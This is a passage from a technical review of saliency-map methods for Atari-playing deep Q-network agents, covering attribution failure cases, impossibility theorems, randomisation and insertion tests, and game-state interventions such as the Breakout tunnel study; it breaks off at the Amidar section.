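(Q(s, a) − [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)])²

at states the agent has visited. No derivative with respect to a pixel appears in this formula. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to one action's Q-value changes that value by at most 0.001, which hardly affects the error, but it changes the derivative by up to 10. Two networks with nearly equal Q-values can therefore have quite different maps.

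A gradient can mislead even when the function is linear. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, belong to the same object and have the same brightness in every frame the agent has seen. Then 2x₁, 2x₂ and 1000x₁ − 998x₂ have the same value on all those frames, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1000, −998). We can't tell from those frames which gradient is right, because changing one pixel without the other produces a frame unlike any the agent has seen. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features vary together like this. They are independent researchers, and others need to check their claim, but the example above doesn't depend on it.

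The gradient of the Q-value difference, D, is especially prone to mislead. If two networks' Q-values for Seaquest agree to within 0.02, or about a tenth of one percent, their values for D can still differ by 0.04, which is the average action gap that Wang and colleagues measured. Where the agent nearly always goes left, training rarely corrects a single-stream network's Q(right), yet the gradient of Q(right) has the same weight in the map of D as the gradient of Q(left).

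All this concerns what training permits, but trained networks may well be smoother than the training error requires. One could test this by training two agents from different random starting weights and comparing their gradients on frames where their values for D agree.

### Three proposed repairs

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value gives

xᵢ · ∂D/∂xᵢ.

For a linear function without a constant term, multiplying each derivative by its input gives the exact contributions of the inputs, which add up to the output. This method also removes marks from empty black background. It doesn't help with saturation, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because a derivative of zero stays zero when multiplied by the input. In the ripple example it can make matters worse. At x = 0.2π, or about 0.63, the derivative is 10 and the product is 6.3, which is more than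 D.

Gradient times input also treats zero as the absence of a feature, an assumption that usually goes unstated. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Encoding black as 1 and white as 0, and adjusting the first layer to match, would change the map without changing how the agent plays. They add that multiplying by the input may make a map look sharp simply because the image is sharp.

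SmoothGrad, their own method, deals with rapid variation. It adds random noise to the input *n* times and averages the resulting gradients:

(1/n) Σₖ ∇D(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is drawn from N(0, σ²).

For the ripple, this average tends to 10 cos(100x) · exp(−(100σ)²/2). With σ = 0.1 it is practically zero, as it should be. With σ = 0.01, a derivative of 10 falls only to about 6, because the noise is too narrow to cover a full ripple. The ripples cancel only if the derivatives keep their signs until they are averaged. If the software takes absolute values first, the average stays near 6.4 however wide the noise.

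The user must therefore now choose a noise level. Smilkov and colleagues recommend 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and found little improvement beyond 50 samples, but they judged this by eye, on image classifiers. SmoothGrad helped most where an object stood against a uniform background, which is common in Atari games. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that the method smooths anything and describes its result as the ordinary map plus terms in higher derivatives. For the ripple, both descriptions give the same answer because those terms cancel the slope.

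*AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to samples outside the valid range of pixel values. Half the samples at a black pixel are darker than black, so this affects most of the input on a mostly black Atari screen. SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. In the capped example, a sample has a nonzero gradient only if the noise lowers *x* from 2 to below 1, which happens in fewer than 1% of samples when σ = 0.4.

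Integrated gradients, which add up derivatives between a baseline x′ and the actual input, address saturation directly. Along a straight path, the formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂D(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the capped example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals D(2) − D(0). In general, the attributions add up to D(x) − D(x′), a property called completeness. This also means that the ripple's attribution from a baseline of 0 can't exceed 0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps and advise checking that the attributions add up to D(x) − D(x′).

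Completeness doesn't guarantee a sensible split between inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 with a baseline of zero and x₁ < x₂, integrated gradients attribute the entire change to x₁ and nothing to x₂, though either could change the action. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with a method that gives each input half, and call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients are also vulnerable to small ripples in D. With the input at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0), adding 0.001 sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to D changes the attribution of x₁ by +10 and that of x₂ by −10, because x₁ equals x₂ along the whole path. These changes cancel in the total, so the attributions still pass the completeness check.

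Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path as the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves four new results that single out integrated gradients within a class of baseline methods. The user must still choose the baseline, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) lists dependence on that choice as the method's most notable practical limitation.

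### A black baseline on a black screen

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-black baseline because it shows no object and gives class scores near zero. Most Atari screens are largely black. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the integrated gradients formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. For a black pixel the distance is 0 − 0, so its attribution is zero however steep the gradient is. A black background therefore disappears from the map regardless of what the network has learned.

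This matters when an agent responds to an empty space. Suppose it goes left because the left lane is clear, so that

D = 0.5 − x,

where *x* is the brightness at the spot where an enemy would appear. At present *x* is 0. Putting an enemy there makes x = 1 and D = −0.5, and the agent goes right. The plain gradient marks this pixel, correctly. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from black both give it zero. A white baseline would give it 1, but would give zero to every white object on the screen.

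| Method | min(1, x) − 0.5 at x = 2 | 5 + 0.1 sin(100x) at x = 0.2π | 0.5 − x at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing *x* change the action? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient (size) | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad (size), σ = 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four methods gets all three cases right.

A Q-network may also prefer one action over another on a black screen. If D is 0.04 on the current frame and −0.5 on a black one, the attributions add up to 0.54. Nearly all of that total reflects the network's preference for right on the black screen, not its preference on the current frame. The path between the two consists of dimmed copies of the current frame, most of which the agent has probably never seen.

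A baseline that matches the question is a frame as similar as possible to the current one, but in which the agent would have gone right. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods in medical settings* (2025) supports this with a theorem that if the function's gradient is bounded and doesn't change too fast, a baseline closer to the true counterfactual has a tighter upper bound on its attribution error. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a frame, and ReLU networks violate the condition on how fast the gradient changes wherever their slope jumps.

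### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that no attribution method that is both complete and linear can reliably answer questions about changes to an input. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

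Fix an input, one feature, and a range of ±δ around the feature's current value. Now take two rival accounts of how the output behaves in that range, for example that it rises with the feature or that it falls. A user who sees only the attributions has to decide which account is true. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first account when it holds, and sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second when that holds, each for the least favourable network. Then

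specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the network and tosses a coin reaches the bound, so no rule for reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

Two conditions must hold. First, the feature must be able to take values beyond the range, and the baseline must put some weight on those values. Second, the class of possible networks must be rich enough to match either account inside the range and any continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second condition. A black pixel with a black baseline fails the baseline requirement, but its integrated gradient is zero for every network and so carries no information about any of them.

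The proof changes the function D far from the input *x*. With a single feature, the integrated gradient is D(x) − D(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Whether D is rising, falling or flat around *x*, one can therefore produce any attribution by adjusting D(x′). So a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. For a Q-network, integrated gradients alone can't establish whether the agent responds to a modest change in the score display.

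Attribution methods often do poorly even on trained networks, which could in principle be easier to read than the theorem's worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and tested whether attributions predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance almost everywhere. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the three image data sets. However, these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled only ten per image. People who read a saliency map look at whole objects, whose effects may be easier to predict.

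*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributing importance to individual features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for attributions to groups. This favours treating a ball or an enemy as one unit, as Li and colleagues' object maps do.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by questioning the axioms. They show that if a method satisfies completeness and linearity and gives unused features zero, it must equal the gradient times (input − baseline) plus a remainder. If the method also varies continuously with the function, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where *d* is the number of inputs, *M* is the function's greatest curvature and *L* is a constant of the method. This bound is loose for an Atari network, which has 28,224 inputs. They extend the result to ReLU networks by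 rounding off the bends, but the curvature at a bend grows without limit as the rounding shrinks.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose dropping completeness, keeping linearity, and requiring that functions with nearly equal values get nearly equal attributions. The raw gradient fails this requirement, as in the earlier example of a sine added to a Q-value. Any linear method that meets it computes a weighted average of the function's values over many inputs, so the user must also choose the weights. Taimeskhanov and Garreau don't test this on game-playing agents.

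The impossibility theorem leaves several things possible. Attributions can identify a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient reliably detects whether an output responds to a feature, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a range δ. Then *n* random trials give no false alarms and detect the effect with probability at least

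1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for a probability above 90%. Changing ten pixels together raises the number to roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could search all possible Atari screens this way. Answering a particular question takes far less computation. For example, testing whether the agent would still have gone left with a car in the next lane takes only a frame with the car there and a single forward pass.

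## Do the maps depend on the trained network, and do the marked pixels matter to it?

Researchers can check a saliency map against its network by computation rather than by eye. In a parameter randomisation test, they replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. In an insertion or deletion test, they uncover or hide pixels in the order the map ranks them and measure how the network's output changes. The best-known results for gradient maps come from image classifiers, and only some of those results carry over to Q-networks.

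### The parameter randomisation test

A network with random weights has learned nothing about its task. If a method produces nearly the same map for this network as for the trained one, the map can't be showing anything that the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Compute the saliency map of a trained network for one input and one output.
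2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and leave the other layers alone.
3. Compute the map again for the same input and output.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until every layer is random.

They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on. Their main measure of similarity was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also used two measures of visual structure, SSIM, which compares the maps patch by patch, and another that compares the directions of their edges. The networks included Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

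The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the layers became random. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason.

In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation stayed high for absolute values, but with the signs kept it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's shape shows through whatever the gradient is. On an Atari screen, the black background would stay blank whatever the weights, so the shapes of the objects would always be visible.

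The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. To see why an untrained network's map might show edges, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network with one 3 by 3 filter, a layer of ReLUs and a sum. The derivative of its output with respect to a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. On a flat patch of the image, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and so does the derivative, even if the filter's weights are random. The argument applies to the plain gradient too, so a gradient map that outlines the objects in a game isn't evidence that the network learned about them.

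### What later studies revised

The plain gradient may have passed partly because it is noisy. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Unless the covariance is negative, the factor is lowest when the covariance is zero, and two maps of pure noise have a covariance close to zero. A method that ignored the network and produced fresh noise every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, prove this and point out that gradients in ReLU networks are known to resemble noise.

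They also compared the randomisation test with a direct check of faithfulness on image classifiers. They covered parts of a photograph with a blurred copy and checked whether the output changed most where the map was brightest. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this check than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although the randomisation test ranks it below all three.

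Their other objection is that a faithful map should partly survive the randomisation of the top layers. The standard Atari network makes this easy to see. Each of its Q-values is a weighted sum of 512 hidden units *h*, so the gradient is

∂Q(s, a)/∂xᵢ = Σₖ wₖ ∂hₖ/∂xᵢ.

If no hidden unit responds to pixel *i*, this sum is zero whether the weights are learned or random. If many units respond strongly, the sum is likely to be large in both cases. A map of absolute values should therefore keep some of its pattern when only the output layer is random, because the layers below still determine which pixels can have an effect.

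Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the resemblance between maps from trained and random networks to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains one object, which determines the correct label. Both networks could yield a map of the digit, and the resemblance would be no evidence against the method. So they built tasks in which only one of several objects matters. In one, each image joined a picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to a picture from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first. In the examples they show, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but marked both pictures for the random one, so guided backpropagation passed the test. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the many methods in use.

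By this reasoning, Breakout is a poor game for the test. Its ball, paddle and bricks all affect play, so a random network's map could match a trained one's because nearly everything on the screen matters. Seaquest would be a better choice, because some of its fish are too far away to affect the next move.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods which leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to randomisation. But it suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change in a gradient map could come from added noise rather than the loss of what the network had learned.

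After these revisions, failing the test is a reason to suspect a map, but passing it is little evidence that the map shows what drives the agent's choice. In the driving example, random weights would almost certainly change the map of Q(left), so the map passes, even though the score that dominates it has no effect on the steering.

### The dispute over guided backpropagation

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro replied to the 2018 result with agents trained on Breakout and Seaquest, and concluded that the comparison with edge detectors does not seem to hold for deep reinforcement learning. Their agents included dueling Q-networks, a recurrent Q-network with attention that scored 9,521 points in Seaquest, and two actor-critic agents. They judged the maps by watching videos, and called a map stable if its highlights appeared on most frames and unstable if they appeared only on every fourth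 or fifth. The plain gradient maps had so much noise, often mixed in with the important objects, that they considered the method very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable maps for every agent in both games.

The complaint that plain gradient maps are hard to read is consistent with their success in the randomisation test, because noise makes a map hard to read and also makes the test easy to pass.

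The researchers' strongest evidence is that the maps helped them find faults. Maps led them to the two errors in the value stream of the Seaquest agent that still scored 3,000 to 3,500 points. In an actor-critic agent that failed to learn, the gradients from output to input were zero. Mapping the layers one at a time showed that only the first three had begun to learn, and the higher layers started learning once the researchers replaced the bidirectional recurrent layers above them with ordinary ones. Maps also helped them find frames stacked in the wrong order.

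These cases show that the maps depended on something besides the edges in the image, which counts against the most extreme reading of the 2018 result. An edge detector gives one picture per frame, so it could not have shown a difference between the value and advantage streams. It would also have marked the Breakout paddle as clearly as the ball, but guided backpropagation marked the ball well and the paddle only faintly. In one Seaquest agent's map, a fish level with the submarine was much brighter than fish at other depths.

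Rosynski and colleagues' results don't show that the maps depended on what the agent had learned, because a network with random weights could also respond more to some positions than to others. Their published list of experiments contains no network with randomised weights. The nearest substitute is an agent saved after 325 episodes, when three quarters of its roughly 250,000 actions had been random. They also say that better-trained agents had sharper transitions between positive and negative gradients, but give no measurements. They compare these transitions to a Laplacian filter, a standard tool for finding edges, and suggest that the network has learned a similar filter for whole objects. Such a filter would be hard to tell from an edge detector by eye, because a small object on a black background is nearly all edge.

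A randomisation test compares two maps, so it can't be done by looking at the trained network's map alone. Comparing the two by eye is also unreliable. Adebayo and colleagues could still see the bird in a map whose signed correlation with the original had fallen to zero. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and the guided backpropagation map of a digit still looked like a plausible explanation. Inspection can reveal a gross fault, as it did in the value stream, but Rosynski and colleagues don't report how often a healthy network's map also looked chaotic, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

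They also looked for a link between the maps and the agent's actions. They expected Grad-CAM to emphasise a fish that the submarine was about to chase or avoid, but found no sign of this. The maps might show that an agent detects fish, but they didn't show which fish led to a move.

### A benchmark on four Atari games

A larger and more systematic study uses perturbation maps. Huber and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man (which they call Pac-Man), Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, and tested maps on 1,000 states from each game. They knew of no earlier computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are for deep reinforcement learning agents. They compared five methods:

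- Occlusion Sensitivity covers small squares and records how much the chosen action's Q-value falls.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, with the Q-values of all actions in place of the actor's logits.
- RISE applies many random masks and averages them, weighted by the resulting output.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, deletes different combinations and fits a simple model to the results.
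- SARFA looks for changes specific to the chosen action.

In the randomisation test, they randomised the layers from the output layer down, as Adebayo and colleagues had. They compared each original map with both the new map and the new map multiplied by −1, and kept the higher similarity, so that a map whose signs had flipped would not count as changed. To check the similarity measures, they compared pairs of random maps, which had average similarities below 0.04.

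Most methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient maps in the 2018 classifier study. LIME's maps kept similar edge directions after randomisation, probably because LIME divides a given screen into segments with the same borders for every network. More seriously, Noise Sensitivity's maps hardly changed when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer turns the hidden units into Q-values.

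### Why pooling all actions hides the output layer

Noise Sensitivity gives a region half the sum, over all actions, of the squared changes in the Q-values. Suppose that blurring the region changes the 512 hidden units by a vector Δh. If **W** is the matrix of output weights, the Q-values change by **W**Δh and the region's saliency is

½‖**W**Δh‖².

Now replace **W** with independent random weights of mean zero and variance σ². With *n* actions, the expected saliency is

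½nσ²‖Δh‖².

A region's brightness depends on how far blurring it moves the hidden units, and the still-intact lower layers determine how far they move. So a region that disturbs the hidden units a lot will tend to be bright under almost any output weights. Huber and colleagues similarly explain that pooling all the actions measures a general disturbance of the output layer rather than a change in the action under study.

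To test this, they kept the blur but replaced the pooled formula with the one from Occlusion Sensitivity, which uses only the chosen action. The maps then depended far more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles while keeping the pooled formula made little difference.

However, their new formula both drops the other actions and keeps the sign of the change instead of squaring it. Squaring matters because it makes the expected saliency proportional to ‖Δh‖² even for a single action. Pooling the actions mainly makes the saliency less variable. If the random weights are normally distributed, the standard deviation of a region's saliency is 1.4 times its mean with one action but only a third of its mean with 18. Both changes probably contributed, and squaring the change for the chosen action alone would show how much each did. The same issue affects gradient maps, because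 taking absolute values also removes the sign.

### Insertion and deletion

A map can depend on the weights even if its brightest pixels aren't the ones that matter most. A deletion test checks this by hiding pixels in order of saliency and recording how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from a fully obscured image and uncovers the pixels in the same order. Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion is so similar to how perturbation maps are made. They uncovered 84 of the screen's 7,056 pixels at a time, ran the network after each step and computed the area under the resulting curve. They did this once with black covering the image and once with random noise.

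They evaluated each map twice, against the Q-value of the chosen action and against its advantage, which they estimated by subtracting the average Q-value. The driving example shows why one evaluation isn't enough. With both inputs hidden, Q(left) is 0. Uncovering them in the order given by the gradient map of Q(left) reveals the score first, which raises Q(left) to 15, and then the car, which raises it to 15.02. That result is nearly perfect for the Q-value, but the same order is the worst possible for the advantage of left, which stays at 0 until the car appears and then rises to 0.02.

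Pac-Man gave these average scores:

| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.7 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.1 | −0.01 |
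| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black as the obscuring pattern, Occlusion Sensitivity was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. The two quantities weren't completely separate, since Occlusion Sensitivity still scored 1.23 on the advantage, against 0.06 for random maps. They separated more sharply in Breakout, where Occlusion Sensitivity scored 3.16 on the Q-value, above the random maps' 2.13, but only 0.02 on the advantage, below their 0.07. At least in that game, a map that ranked pixels well for the forecast of reward was no better than a random map for the choice of action.

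Huber and colleagues found a similar contrast with the in-game score in Pac-Man. None of the SARFA maps they examined marked the score, while all the other methods often did. As in the driving example, the score helps to predict reward but not to choose a move.

### When random maps won

The type of perturbation mattered as much as the method. For the same agent and game, changing the squares in Occlusion Sensitivity from black to grey cut its Q-value score from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test and raised it from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test. Blurring behaved much like grey, although its users had hoped it would avoid dependence on a particular colour.

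In the noise test, random maps scored higher on the advantage than all the original methods in Frostbite (0.40, against 0.38 for the next best) and Space Invaders (0.89, against 0.87). These differences are well within chance, given standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2 over 1,000 states, so it is fair to conclude that none of the original methods did better than random in these games. Grey squares and SARFA with blurring later scored higher than the random maps in both games, though only by about 0.15 in Space Invaders.

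The black background probably explains part of this. Covering a black area with a black square changes nothing, so Occlusion Sensitivity gives it no saliency. In the black insertion test, uncovering the same area also changes nothing, so a map scores better if it ranks that area last. In the noise test, uncovering the background does change the image, because it replaces random speckle with the black that the agent normally sees. The background also makes random maps a weak baseline in the black test, because most of their steps uncover only background. A map that marked every non-black pixel could beat them without using the network.

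Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by its value for the complete screen, so every curve ends at 1. If the area is an average over the steps, as the random maps' score of about 0.5 suggests, a score of 3.08 means that partly uncovered screens had Q-values about three times as high, on average, as the complete screen. Occlusion Sensitivity keeps the sign of each change, so it would uncover the pixels that raise the Q-value first and leave dangerous ghosts covered until the end. The area would then be large because the Q-value overshoots its original value, rather than because it recovers that value quickly. Dividing by the original value also gives more weight to states where this value is small, and in Pac-Man it ranged from about 1 to about 50.

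The scores are also close to the best each method could achieve within a limit of three seconds per map. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten selected states and kept those with the best insertion scores within that limit. They concluded that none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general. Each measures relevance in a narrower sense, which depends on the perturbation and on whether one uses the Q-value or the advantage.

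### Testing gradient maps in the same way

Huber and colleagues found that a map's score on a Q-network depends heavily on which output is used and on how the test hides pixels, but they did not test gradient maps, so their results don't show how one would score. Guided backpropagation's success on covered photographs doesn't show this either, because a photograph has no black background and a classifier has no state value.

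*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) ran a deletion test on gradient attributions for networks that plan vehicle routes by repeatedly choosing the next stop. These are not Q-networks, and they do not take pixels as input. Disturbing the stop with the highest gradient attribution changed the network's decision in about 47 to 52% of steps. The study repeated the test on untrained networks. For an attention-based design, trained networks changed their decision only about 1.7 times as often as untrained ones, so part of what the attributions captured came from the design rather than from learning. For other designs the ratio was about 3.5 or more.

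The plain gradient, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT were almost equally faithful by this measure, with rates of changed decisions within 0.02 of each other. But they differed in which kinds of input they marked as most important, so two maps can do equally well in a deletion test and still support different explanations. The result applies only loosely to games, because in route planning the inputs are also the available choices, and disturbing a stop can change the decision by making that stop less attractive.

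A fair test of gradient maps for a Q-network would have to allow for their lack of signs. With a map of absolute values, the test may uncover a dangerous ghost early, which lowers the Q-value and the insertion score even though the ghost matters a great deal. Starting from a black image is also a problem. In the earlier example, the agent goes left because the left lane is empty, and the gradient correctly marks a black pixel. Uncovering that pixel on a black screen has no effect, so it would count against the map. One could instead count the pixels uncovered before the original action becomes the greedy one and stays so, using several obscuring patterns and comparing the gradient of Q(s, a) with that of the Q-value difference. An edge detector would be a more demanding baseline than random maps.

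Even then, every step except the last would use an image that the game can't produce. For example, a screen with half a maze, two ghosts and no Pac-Man is unlike anything in the agent's training. Some of Huber and colleagues' agents gave a completely obscured screen a higher value than the original. A map's insertion score therefore depends partly on how the network responds to such images.

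## Do explanations read off the maps survive changes to the game?

Insertion tests use screens that the game would never draw. An experimenter who controls the game can avoid this with a state intervention, which changes something in the game, such as an enemy's position or the score, and lets the game draw the new screen. If an explanation based on the original saliency map is right, it should still hold after the change. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used this method to test explanations based on gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of agents playing two Atari games. They concluded that saliency maps can be used to form hypotheses about an agent but not to establish them.

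### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

They began with a survey of how researchers used the maps. Among 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, perturbation, object or attention maps, they found 11 that used a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims:

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
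| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| All types | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treated the marked areas as the agent's focus. Of the 21 gradient claims, 17 come from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, who interpret their maps much as a commentator describes a human player. For example, they claim that an Enduro agent celebrates early, because the marks move from the cars to the mileage counter when only 13 cars remain to be overtaken. Two more claims come from Zahavy and colleagues, and one, about the advantage stream in Enduro, comes from Wang and colleagues. The gradient row is good evidence that these researchers skipped the test, but it covers too few papers to give a good estimate of how often others do.

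Researchers tested three of the claims against how the agents played. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. They also inverted the aliens' triangular formation in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. When they watched it play, it mostly died of suffocation.

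Atrey and colleagues also object that many of the claims are unfalsifiable. Their example is Zahavy and colleagues' statement that the Seaquest agent misunderstood a diver as an enemy, since it is unclear what observation could refute it. But the claim can be tested once someone specifies how the misunderstanding would affect the Q-values. If the network takes divers for enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy at the same spot should hardly change the Q-values.

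### Changing the game instead of the picture

The argument for intervening on a game's internal state is that the state comes before the pixels in the chain of causes. The state includes the positions of the player and enemies, the remaining bricks and the score. A rendering program turns it into pixels, the network turns the pixels into outputs, and the resulting actions make up the agent's behaviour. Saliency methods change the pixels after the program has drawn them, so they may produce an image the program could never draw, and the change may not correspond to anything people mention in explanations. For instance, brightening one pixel of an enemy doesn't move the enemy closer.

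The source code of the original games isn't public, so Atrey and colleagues used rewritten versions of Breakout and Amidar. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes this software, which also includes Space Invaders. An experimenter can pause a game, export and edit its state, and resume play. The copies aren't exact, but agents scored similarly in the rewritten and original versions of Breakout and Amidar.

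Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to an image:

- A distortion changes the pixels but leaves the game state and its meaning alone. Most saliency methods make changes of this kind.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept under study. Mirroring a scene across a line of symmetry is an example.
- A fat-hand intervention, a term from causal modelling, is meant to change one thing but also changes the concept under study. Teleporting the player to a new position can do this.

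Whether an intervention preserves meaning depends on the concept. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways preserves "there is a gap in the wall" but may destroy "there is a gap above the paddle". If the agent relies on the second concept, its map should change. So the experimenter must decide in advance which concept the agent is supposed to use, even though that is still unknown.

To make a claim falsifiable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating it in a fixed form:

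*X* is salient → the agent has learned representation *R* → this produces behaviour *B*.

Here *X* is a set of things on the screen, *R* is something the network supposedly computes from the pixels, and *B* is a pattern of actions over many frames. An object's saliency is the average saliency over a box around it. They reason that, because the network's weights are fixed, saliency on *X* should follow the same pattern after any semantics-preserving intervention if the claim is true.

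This prediction concerns only the map. To test the whole claim, an experimenter also has to measure whether the agent still does *B*, since either the map or the behaviour can change without the other.

### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the saliency map for Atrey and colleagues' agent strongly highlighted a gap in the bricks. The natural explanation is that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there. To test this, they mirrored the wall, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. If the agent aimed at tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the gap, but the saliency pattern was different in both mirrored frames.

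They also moved the wall sideways, and saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they tried moving the wall, ball and paddle to the left together, but the pattern still wasn't symmetric. They concluded that saliency on the tunnel depended heavily on location. The evidence is a few example maps, without averages. The mirrored examples are perturbation maps, and the paper's appendix gives gradient results only for Amidar.

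The result refutes the general explanation more clearly than it refutes the map. The agent used the standard Atari network design, in which the 512-unit layer after the convolutional filters has separate weights for each position, so nothing in the design makes the network treat a gap on the right like a gap on the left. Suppose an output contains the term 3*g*, where *g* measures how open the wall is at one spot on the left, and has no such term for the right. A gradient map will correctly mark the spot on the left and leave the right dark, but a mark on one tunnel is not evidence about all tunnels.

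A behavioural test by Tosch and colleagues suggests that this mistake is easy to make. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column and measured how long a trained agent took to hit the one that was left. An agent that builds tunnels should do about as well with a column on the left as with its mirror image on the right. Instead, the agent hit the bricks in one central column very quickly, and took a little longer to hit those in the column to its left and some in the upper left. The remaining bricks all took about equally long. The agent sent the ball to predictable places whatever the layout of the bricks.

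If Atrey and colleagues' agent also preferred certain places, a map that changed with the tunnel's location described the agent well. This is a conjecture, because the two studies trained their agents with different algorithms (A2C for the maps and PPO for the behavioural test).

### The Amidar score

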